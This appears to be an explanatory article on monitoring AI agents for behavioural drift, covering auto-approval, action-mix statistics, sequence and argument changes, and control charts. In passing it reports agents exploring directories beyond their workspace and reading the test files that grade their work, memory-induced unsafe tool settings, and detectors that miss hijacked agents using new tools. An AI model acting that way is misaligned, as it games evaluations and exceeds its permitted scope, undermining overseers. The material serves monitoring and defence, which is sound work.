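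The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. Still, the decline within sessions fits with people ceasing to read. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently paid more attention to some decisions than to others.

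Suppose a company's coding agent makes 1,000 tool calls a week, of which 400 need no permission. People are asked to approve the other 600 and approve 582 (97%). So 982 calls run, 400 of them (41%) without a person's approval. Then the company switches to auto mode, and the classifier blocks six of the 600. Now 994 calls run, none with a person's approval, so the autonomous share rises from 41% to 100%, even though the agent is doing almost the same things to the same files.

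Autonomy has risen by the definition used here, because no person can now refuse an action beforehand. How much practical control the company has lost depends on how carefully people were reading the requests they approved. If the company's log records only "approved" or "denied", the approval rate will go from 97% to 99% and the change will be almost invisible. Recording automatic approvals as a separate value would reveal it, and the operator should also count the actions the classifier blocks.

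Auto mode affects other measures too. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the asking rate will tend to fall and turns will tend to get longer. The starting mode also depends on the software version. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides it, while earlier versions do so only on some plans. Two programmers in one company could therefore get different defaults on the same day. Users can also switch modes during a session, so the log should record the mode for each tool call. Without that record, the company couldn't compare its figures with Anthropic's February results, in which users had to choose auto-approval.

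### Alerts and patients in 24 hospitals

A count of actions can mislead if the number of occasions to act is changing, even when approval works the same way. Hospitals had this problem in 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Nobody approves an alert before it reaches a nurse, but staff still decide on the treatment.

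In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, at most one per patient per day, and aligned the counts by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
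|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The weeks in between are more instructive for monitoring. One week after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic, although a larger share of patients had one. A week later, that share had risen from 9% to 15%, but the total number of alerts was only 9% above its earlier level because there were fewer patients.

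The number of alerts $A$ is the number of patients $n$ times the share $r$ who have an alert. A change in $A$ therefore splits exactly into two parts,

$$\Delta A = \bar{n}\,\Delta r + \bar{r}\,\Delta n$$

where $\Delta$ means the value after minus the value before, and a bar means the average of the two. Here the higher share added about 937 alerts a day and the smaller number of patients removed about 527, which leaves the observed increase of 410.

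The higher share doesn't show that the model had changed. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues think this is enough to explain the rise. They did not check whether the alerts were correct. The total number of alerts still mattered to the nurses, because each one took time when they had little to spare.

The choice of denominator can produce a similar effect without a pandemic. In another hospital study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of a model's predictions in the first two hours of a stay triggered an alert, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% later. If that hospital discharged patients sooner, early predictions would make up more of the total, and the share of predictions that triggered an alert would rise even if the model scored each patient exactly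 as before.

### Separating rate from mix

Dividing by the number of cases solves the problem of a busy or quiet week but not that of a different kind of case. Suppose the retailer now sorts its refund cases into simple and complex ones and compares two days:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases settled without approval | 560 of 800 (70%) | 450 of 600 (75%) |
| Complex cases settled without approval | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
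| All cases settled without approval | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) |

The agent became more autonomous with both kinds of case, yet its activity volume fell by three points. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because complex cases, which the agent usually passes on, rose from 20% to 40% of the total.

The retailer can separate the two influences with the same method as for the alerts. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases that are of type $k$, and $r_k$ the share of those cases that the agent settles without approval. Activity volume is the sum of $w_k r_k$ over the types, and its change is

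$$\Delta V = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\Delta r_k}_{\text{rate effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{r}_k\,\Delta w_k}_{\text{mix effect}}$$

Simple cases made up 70% of the total on average over the two days, and complex cases 30%. The rate effect in percentage points is

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 = +6.5$$

The agent settled 72.5% of simple cases and 25% of complex ones on average, so the mix effect is

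$$72.5 \times (-0.2) + 25 \times 0.2 = -9.5$$

They add up to the three-point fall. The retailer should look for the cause of the +6.5 in the agent, its instructions or its model, and for the cause of the −9.5 in the cases customers are sending.

Averaging the two days is a convention. Using the first day's mix as the weights would give a rate effect of +6 and a mix effect of −9, and using the second day's would give +7 and −10. Each effect has the same direction under all three methods here, but the choice can matter when the two effects are small or the mix has changed a lot. The retailer should pick one method and keep using it.

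Applying each day's rates to the baseline mix may be simpler for a regular chart. The second day would then show 66%, since $0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 30 = 66$, next to the unadjusted 57%. The retailer needs both figures, because the adjusted one is better for spotting a change in the agent and the unadjusted one shows how many cases its employees will have to handle.

The accuracy of the split depends on the groups. If the complex cases on the second day were easier than those on the first, part of the apparent rate effect is a change in mix within that group. Finer groups reduce this problem but contain fewer cases each, so their rates vary more by chance. Sometimes the records don't allow a split. Between the April and September 2026 releases of their data, Baumann and colleagues more than tripled the number of sessions, and Claude Code's share of them fell from 85% to 69%. The proportion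 of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. A reader can't tell from those totals alone how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from different developers and products.

The retailer should also sort cases by facts that exist before the agent starts work, such as the order value or the type of claim. If the agent decides which cases are complex, its labels can change along with its behaviour. Suppose that on the first day it had labelled as complex 100 of the simple cases it passed on. The rate for simple cases would have been 80% instead of 70%, and the rate for complex cases 13% instead of 20%, although every customer would have received the same decision.

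## Measuring what kinds of action the system takes

The refund agent can keep settling 60% of its cases while it checks fewer records, pays before checking, pays larger amounts or starts using an unfamiliar tool. These are all changes in activity pattern, and no single measure detects them all. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting changes caused by an agent's stored memory, looks for differences in the agent's choice of tool, the arguments it uses and how it arranges its calls. It counts any one of these differences as a change. An operator can look for the same differences in its logs, starting with the share of calls in each category.

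### Shares of each kind of action

Suppose the agent's tool calls fall into four categories, and the retailer has 1,000 calls from a baseline week and 1,000 from a recent one.

| Category | Baseline share | Recent share | Relative change | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 50% | 35% | −30% | 0.0535 |
| Message a customer | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Issue a refund | 20% | 35% | +75% | 0.0839 |
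| Escalate to an employee | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their borrowers still resemble the people whose records went into a credit model. If $q_i$ is the baseline share of category $i$ and $p_i$ its recent share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. Here the total is about 0.137. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Below 0.10 no action is needed, between 0.10 and 0.25 the shift deserves investigation, and above 0.25 it is material. By that rule of thumb, the refund agent has changed moderately.

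The rule does not account for the number of observations. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people apply it without considering how often it raises false alarms or misses changes. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equally common categories and only 50 observations, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials when nothing had changed. They also complain that with 500 observations it almost never reached 0.25 after a real shift of 0.1. That is less of a fault, since 0.1 is well below 0.25, but the false alarms in small samples are a serious problem for anyone monitoring an agent that rarely acts.

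A chi-squared test takes the sample size into account. It compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that the retailer would expect if both weeks had the same mix:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

There were 850 reads over the two weeks, so the expected number is 425 a week, and the counts of 500 and 350 each differ from it by 75. The expected number of refunds is 275 a week. The chi-squared statistic, summed over all eight cells, is 67.4. With four categories the test has three degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the evidence for a change looks very strong.

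With 100 calls in each week and the same shares, chi-squared is only 6.7, which is not significant at the 5% level. PSI is still 0.137 because it measures the size of the shift in the sample, while chi-squared measures how hard the shift is to explain by chance. When each period contains $n$ calls and the shift is modest, chi-squared is roughly $n/2$ times PSI.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a category that moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A standard test returns a p-value of 0.15%, although few people would act on so small a shift. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user instead decide in advance how far a category may move, say five percentage points, and test whether the shift exceeds that tolerance. A retailer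 could set the tolerance by deciding how many extra refunds it would want to know about.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a third way to compare shares. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it to compare survey answers from models with those from people. It measures how far each distribution lies from $M$, the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

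Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. The refund agent's JSD is 0.017, out of a maximum of 0.69. For small shifts, JSD is about an eighth of PSI, so the 0.10 threshold for PSI doesn't apply to JSD.

The divergence is also above zero for agents that have not changed. *AgentMark* (2026) compared the probabilities that agents gave for their possible next actions in repeated runs of the same tasks. The divergence was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. It was higher over whole runs, averaging 0.18 on a set of tool-use tasks and 0.46 in a simulated household, because runs that had taken different paths faced different choices. These figures are for single decisions and are not comparable with the 0.017 for pooled shares. A retailer can find its own normal level by computing the divergence between pairs of baseline weeks.

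All the measures of shares work poorly for rare actions. If deletions rise from 0.1% to 0.4% of calls, they add only 0.004 to PSI. du Pisanie and colleagues discuss a measure that would detect this rise, the largest relative change in any category (here 300%), but warn that it is too sensitive to changes in small groups. In 1,000 calls, the rise is from one deletion to four, which could easily be chance. When an action is both rare and dangerous, reading the individual log entries makes more sense than waiting for a statistically significant result.

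### Calls in the same session are not independent

The chi-squared test assumes that each call is a separate piece of evidence. In practice a difficult case may lead to a dozen reads in a row, and another session may consist mostly of messages. Medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment have the same problem, and *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a standard adjustment, the design effect:

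$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls per session and $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the proportion of total variance that comes from differences between sessions. With 20 calls per session and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Dividing 67.4 by 2.9 gives 23.2, which is still far above 7.8, so the conclusion holds. With only 300 calls a week, the unadjusted statistic would be 20.2 and look decisive, but the adjusted one would be 7.0, which is not significant.

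Dependence between calls in a session also inflates PSI when nothing has changed. With four categories and 100 independent calls in each week, PSI averages about 0.06 by chance. If those 100 calls come from five sessions of 20, the average rises to about 0.17, which is more than the value in the example. A small operator that followed the usual thresholds would investigate noise in many weeks.

Unequal session lengths increase the design effect, because $n$ should then be an average that weights each session by its number of calls. Suppose that 40 sessions have ten calls each and six have 100. The plain average is about 22, but the weighted average is 64, which gives a design effect of 7.3. Coding agents are an extreme case because they have a few very long sessions. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 makes standard errors 3.3 times as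 large when each cluster has 1,000 observations.

An operator can use simulation instead of estimating the correlation. It pools the sessions from both weeks, splits them randomly into two new groups, and recalculates chi-squared or PSI. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the statistic gets by chance. du Pisanie and colleagues find critical values in a similar way, but they draw individual customers. For an agent, the unit should be the whole session, or the whole user if a few people account for many sessions. Testing every week causes more false alarms, which need a separate correction.

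### Ratios of linked actions

In the example, the agent made 500 reads and 200 refunds in the baseline week and 350 of each in the recent week, so reads per refund fell from 2.5 to 1.0. A manager would probably care most about this drop, but it is hard to see in the shares. The PSI of 0.137 counts as a moderate change, even though the agent now looks at less than half as many records for each refund. General distance measures like PSI treat the categories as interchangeable labels, so the result would be the same if the figures for messages and refunds were swapped in both weeks.

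A ratio between the counts of two actions is only useful when one action is supposed to support the other. For a coding agent, the obvious choice is files read per edit, which came up in complaints about Claude Code in 2026. The operator should choose a few such ratios beforehand, because an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and each week the ratios for some of them will change by chance.

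An average of one read per refund could mean one read before every refund, or three reads before a third of them and none before the rest. The retailer should also count the refunds that had no earlier read in the same case. It can't tell from either figure why reads have fallen. A harness update that merges two lookups into one would also lower the ratio.

### The order of actions

Shares and ratios both ignore order. Suppose that the agent handles 100 cases, each with one read, one refund and one message. In the baseline week it reads before paying in 90 cases and pays first in ten. Later it pays first in 40. Each action still makes up a third of the calls, PSI is zero, and there is still one read per refund. A transition table, which records how often one action follows another, does reveal the change:

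| After | Next action | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of case | Read | 90% | 60% |
| Start of case | Refund | 10% | 40% |
| Read | Refund | 90% | 60% |
| Read | Message | 10% | 40% |
| Refund | Message | 90% | 60% |
| Refund | Read | 10% | 40% |

To fill in a row, the retailer counts how often that pair of actions occurred and divides by the total number of transitions from the first action. It can then test each starting point as it tested the shares. For the start of the case, chi-squared is 24 on one degree of freedom, well above the 5% threshold of 3.8. An agent with 40 tools has 1,600 possible pairs, most of which will be too rare to compare, so it helps to group the tools into categories first.

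A transition table also records only which action follows which. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a file and sends the summary through an external email service. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but together they may send personal details outside the company. *SafetyDrift* therefore models the agent's accumulated situation, including what data it has been exposed to and whether its actions can be undone, and estimates the chance of an eventual violation. An operator can use a simple version of this by splitting "send email" into two categories, according to whether the agent has already read personal data in that session.

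Edit distance compares whole sequences of actions. On Yagubyan's similarity score, "read, refund, message" and "refund, read, message" are two edits apart over three steps, so their similarity is one third. Random pairs of cases from the baseline week have an average similarity of 0.88, because most cases follow the usual order. Pairs of one baseline case and one later case average 0.72, and the gap between the two averages indicates drift.

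Similarity should be judged against the agent's own baseline because normal values vary widely. In Yagubyan's tests, similarity across repeated runs of identical tasks ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. It averaged 0.79 for vague requests and 0.89 for clear ones. Live cases are never identical, so their similarity will usually be lower, and a shift towards complicated cases will reduce it further. The retailer should compare cases of the same type or give the agent a fixed set of test cases.

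In the same experiment, 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two calls, and Yagubyan suggests that checking only those calls would be enough. That seems too optimistic, because the tasks needed only two or three calls on average, the other 40% of the differences began later, and a refund agent's most important action usually comes near the end.

*AgentSpy* (2026) uses low similarity between repeated runs to find activity unrelated to the task. People who inspected the logs found agents exploring directories around their workspace, contacting irrelevant online services and, in six tasks, reading the test files that would grade their work. The method misses such activity if it occurs in every run. In another task, for example, an agent ignored the validation scripts it had been given and checked a bibliography directly against an online database in all three runs. Edit distance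 also counts every edit equally, so skipping a polite message counts as much as skipping the check before a payment.

### Changes in the arguments

The agent can call the same tools in the same order and still act differently. Suppose one refund in ten rises from $50 to $190, just under the $200 limit. The median refund stays the same and the average rises by only $14, but at 540 refunds a day the retailer pays out an extra $7,560 daily. Tracking the 90th and 95th percentiles, and the share of refunds within $20 of the limit, would make the change easier to see. The retailer can also sort refunds into bands by amount and calculate PSI across the bands. Dividing each refund by the value of the order shows whether the agent is refunding a larger share of each order or prices have risen.

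For arguments that are not numbers, Yagubyan divides the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both. If one call refunds $84 on order 55120 with the reason "damaged" and another refunds $85 for the same order and reason, they share two of four distinct pairs, so the score is 0.5. The score would be the same if the second refund were $200. The measure also treats "Alice" and "alice" as different, which helps explain why low scores did not predict mistakes in that study.

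Some changes in arguments matter a great deal. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models in 105 scenarios where the agent's memory contained personal facts unrelated to its work. A user's habit of skimming novels, for example, could lead the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. With memories that expressed such a preference, 38 to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, compared with 5 to 12% with neutral memories.

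These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings of the kind that could shift. They tested 100 of the tools and produced the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools and three of 50 others. One vulnerable setting controls whether a code repository is private or public. The log would show the same tool name either way, so an operator should list the few settings that affect security or money and track how often the agent chooses each value.

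### New tools and new targets

Some of the measures above fail when an agent uses a tool for the first time. PSI divides by the baseline share, which is zero for a new tool, so the index becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to replace zero with a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. If a new tool accounts for 1% of recent calls, it adds 0.046 to PSI with a replacement of 0.01% and 0.092 with one of 0.0001%. Potgieter and colleagues' version leaves out categories with no recent observations. This keeps PSI finite when an action disappears, but if an agent stopped escalating cases altogether, that category would add nothing to the index. JSD stays finite whether an action appears or disappears, though a new tool with 1% of calls raises it by only 0.0035.

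Detectors that count calls to known tools can fail more completely when an agent uses new ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that represents each run by how often the agent called each tool that appeared in the training data. A run that uses only new tools becomes a row of zeros. The paper also uses ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data.

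A simpler safeguard is to list every tool and target in the baseline and send a notice the first time a new one appears. The retailer knows which tools it has installed, so a new name in the log means someone has changed the setup. Targets need broader categories, because nearly every refund goes to a new customer and would trigger a notice. The agent should rarely email a new kind of address or read a new database table. For a coding agent that runs most actions through one command tool, the list should record the programs and websites in its commands.

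The baseline also has to be long enough. Sharif's draft standard keeps a rolling 24-hour baseline beside a 90-day one. A monthly accounting report would look new to the first and familiar to the second. Even a long baseline will miss some normal behaviour, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, borrows a formula from ecology to estimate how much. If the log contains $d$ distinct sequences of actions, of which $f_1$ appear once and $f_2$ appear twice, the estimated total is

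$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If 40 distinct sequences have been observed, 12 of them once and six twice, the estimated total is 52. About 12 normal sequences have probably not appeared yet, so seeing a new one is weak evidence of drift.

A list of new targets won't show whether the agent has started favouring an old one. Sharif suggests measuring this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of each recipient's squared share of the actions. If 540 refunds go to 540 customers, the index is 0.0019. If 54 of them go to a single account and the rest go to different customers, it is 0.0117, about six times as high, even if that account was already in the baseline.

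### Evidence from 177,000 tools

The largest study of the mix of agents' actions, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers many organisations. It includes 177,436 tools from 19,388 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model used each tool's name and description to classify it as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data) or action (changing something outside the agent). People who labelled samples of the tools agreed with 81% of the model's classifications.

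Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from the two main public registries of such software. The share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

However, a download shows only that a person or an automated process installed the server, perhaps on a new virtual machine for a coding agent. The agent may then call the tool 10,000 times or never. Download counts also leave out installs from cached copies and private mirrors, as well as servers that run remotely and need no download. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data.

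The study also treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers eight tools that write data and two that read it, 1,000 downloads count as 8,000 uses of action tools and 2,000 of perception tools, even if every agent only reads. On one of the registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so one popular browser tool could change the overall share. The starting point is also easily skewed, because the protocol was new in November 2024 and still had only about 80,000 monthly downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

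Stein acknowledges these limits and suggests that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things. They don't show that 65% of what agents do is action, so that number is a poor benchmark for an operator's own logs, which contain the actual calls.

### Combining the measures into one score

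Many measures can be combined into a single score. *AgentAssay* turns each run into a list of numbers that includes the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, errors and cost. It then uses Hotelling's $T^2$ test to check whether the averages of several measures, taken together, have shifted by more than their normal variation would explain. The test can detect that an agent has switched to a slower set of tools even when it still completes every task. But before testing, the method keeps only the combinations of measures that explain 95% of the variation between runs. A rare deletion contributes little to that variation, so it may be lost at this step.

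The Agent Stability Index, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposed in January, combines 12 components in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of outputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 25% | Mix of tools; order of calls; arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 25% | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its role |
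| Behavioural boundaries | 20% | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three components in each group and adds up the weighted averages:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The operator then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

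Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that the success rate was 87% in stable systems and 51% in drifting ones. All 847 workflows were simulated, and so were the expert labels used to decide whether an answer was correct. The limitations section is confusing because it refers to data from financial services companies and observation windows of up to 18 months, whereas the methods section describes simulated periods of equivalent length. Rath promised to release the code on publication. Because the results follow from the simulation's assumptions, they can't show how often real agents drift or whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold for the alarm.

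The published formula has problems. A quarter of the weight goes to coordination between agents, which doesn't apply to a retailer with only one agent. Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergence have no upper limit, so someone has to decide how to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, and that choice affects the score. A baseline of 20 interactions is also very small for comparing a mix of tools.

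The weights can also hide a large change. If the refund agent abandoned its usual mix of tools and that component fell from 1 to 0, the index would drop by only 0.083. If the components for call order and arguments also fell to 0 while the rest stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not sound.

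## Deciding whether a change is real

On a normal day the refund agent settles about 600 of its 1,000 cases, but rarely exactly 600. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the daily share, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1{,}000}} = 0.0155$$

or 1.55 percentage points. Suppose the agent settles 632 cases on a Tuesday. That is 2.07 standard errors above the baseline, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would report a significant change.

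The retailer will run the same test on Wednesday and every day after. At the 5% level, the test gives a false alarm on about one in 20 days when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm within 30 such days is 79%, and the retailer can expect about 18 a year. After investigating that many false alarms, employees will probably start ignoring them.

Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) looked for changes in the language models that companies use as "judges" to score another model's answers. One common method compares recent scores with a baseline at the 5% significance level and repeats the test after every new score. When Li ran it on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams built from one data set and 67% of those built from another.

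An operator needs a rule designed for repeated checks. Operators usually describe such a rule by its average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change.

### Control charts

The simplest rule is the Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. It raises an alarm when the day's share $x_t$ is more than three standard errors from the baseline $\mu_0$:

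$$|x_t - \mu_0| > 3\sigma$$

For the refund agent, the limits are 55.4% and 64.6%. Chance alone takes the share outside them on 0.27% of days, which means a false alarm about every 370 days on average. The wait varies a lot, and there is an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first month.

The chart detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If the share rises by one standard error to 61.55% and stays there, each day's share has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the first crossing takes 44 days on average. In that time the agent settles about 680 more cases than it would have at the old share.

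The chart is slow because it looks at each day by itself. Twenty days slightly above 60% are good evidence of a change even if none of them is unusual. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds such days together. It first converts each day's share to standard errors, $z_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma$, and then keeps two sums, one for rises and one for falls:

$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k)$$
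$$C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - z_t - k)$$

The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each day pulls the sums back towards zero when nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift the operator wants to detect. With that setting, no other chart with the same false alarm rate detects a shift of that size sooner on average. For a shift of one standard error, the usual settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

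In the following example, the agent's true share rises from 60% to 61.55% on day 3:

| Day | Cases settled | $z_t$ | $C_t^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 594 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 608 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 622 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 611 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 633 | 2.13 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 604 | 0.26 | 2.53 |
| 7 | 627 | 1.74 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 618 | 1.16 | 4.44 |
| 9 | 609 | 0.58 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 625 | 1.61 | 5.63 (alarm) |

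The alarm comes on the eighth day of the change, although no day came near the Shewhart limit of 646 cases. The sum also helps to date the change. It was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the change began on day 2, one day too early. An operator can estimate the new level with a formula from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*,

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu_0 + \sigma\left(k + \frac{C_t^+}{N}\right)$$

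where $N$ is the number of days since the sum was last at zero. Here $N$ is 9 and the estimate is 61.7%.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) uses past days differently. It is a running average in which older days count for less and less:

$$E_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, today has a weight of 20%, yesterday 16% and the day before 12.8%. Once the chart has run for a few weeks, its limits settle at

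$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

With $L = 2.938$, the control limits for the refund agent are 58.5% and 61.5%. The EWMA is easier to explain to a manager than a CUSUM because the line on its chart is an estimate of the current share.

The table applies the average run lengths from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to the refund agent:

| Lasting shift | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
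|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
| 0.77 points | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1.55 points | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.10 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 4.65 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA perform nearly equally well, and both detect small shifts much faster than the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for the largest shift in the table, so factories often run it alongside a CUSUM. The retailer could do the same, but false alarms would be somewhat more frequent.

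These delays depend on the number of cases per day. A shop with 50 cases a day has a standard error of 6.9 points, so the same CUSUM would take ten days to detect a shift of 6.9 points and far longer to detect one of 1.55 points.

### Adaptive windows

Unlike the charts, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't need a baseline or a choice of shift to look for. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes it, the method keeps a window of recent data that grows while nothing changes. After each new observation, it checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with different averages. If so, it reports drift and discards the older part.

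In the original version, two parts with $n_0$ and $n_1$ observations count as different when their averages are further apart than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$$

The sensitivity $\delta$ is an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at any one check. If $\delta$ is 0.002 and the window holds 28 days of cases from before a change and ten from after it, the two averages must differ by 3.5 points for ADWIN to detect the change. To find a shift of 1.55 points, ADWIN would need about 82 days of cases on each side of the change, whereas the CUSUM needs ten days after it. ADWIN is useful for an operator with hundreds of measures and no time to tune a chart for each, but a tuned CUSUM is better for the few measures that matter most.

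### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Every control chart eventually raises a false alarm. Other methods, which are easiest to understand as betting, can limit the probability of *ever* raising one. A gambler starts with $1 and bets each day that the agent's share has risen, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. For the refund agent, a suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by $e^{z_t - 0.5}$ each day. While the share stays at its baseline, this factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the share rises by one standard error and stays there, the money typically grows by about 65% a day.

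The gambler's money $M_t$ is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence against "nothing has changed". A result called Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by luck:

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

If the retailer raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. In the CUSUM example, a gambler who started on day 3 would have $43 by day 7.

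The guarantee has a price when the change comes late. A gambler who started 100 days before the change would have lost money on most of those days, and would need roughly another 100 days just to get back to $1. E-detectors solve this by adding a new gambler with $1 every day. Their combined money is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,e^{z_t - 0.5}$$

and an alarm at $1/\alpha$ gives an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$ days. Because new money keeps arriving, a false alarm will come eventually, as with a control chart.

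The CUSUM is closely related to this betting method. If the retailer tracks only the richest gambler instead of the total, the logarithm of that gambler's money is $C_t^+$, and the usual threshold of 5 corresponds to $148. Betting therefore adds little to a CUSUM for a single share with a well-known baseline. It helps more when the baseline distribution is unknown.

Conformal test martingales are e-processes for that situation, because they use only ranks. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain how they work. Suppose the retailer wants to monitor the size of refunds. It compares each new refund with all the earlier ones and calculates $p_t$, the fraction that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value of $p_t$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The gambler's money is multiplied each time by

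$$1 + \epsilon\,(p_t - 0.5)$$

where $\epsilon = -1$ is a bet on unusually large refunds. A refund in the top 2% multiplies the money by 1.48, and one that 90% of refunds equal or exceed multiplies it by 0.6. The only assumption is that, without a change, the refunds could have arrived in any order with equal probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for the method, including a version that restarts the betting so that it reacts better to late changes.

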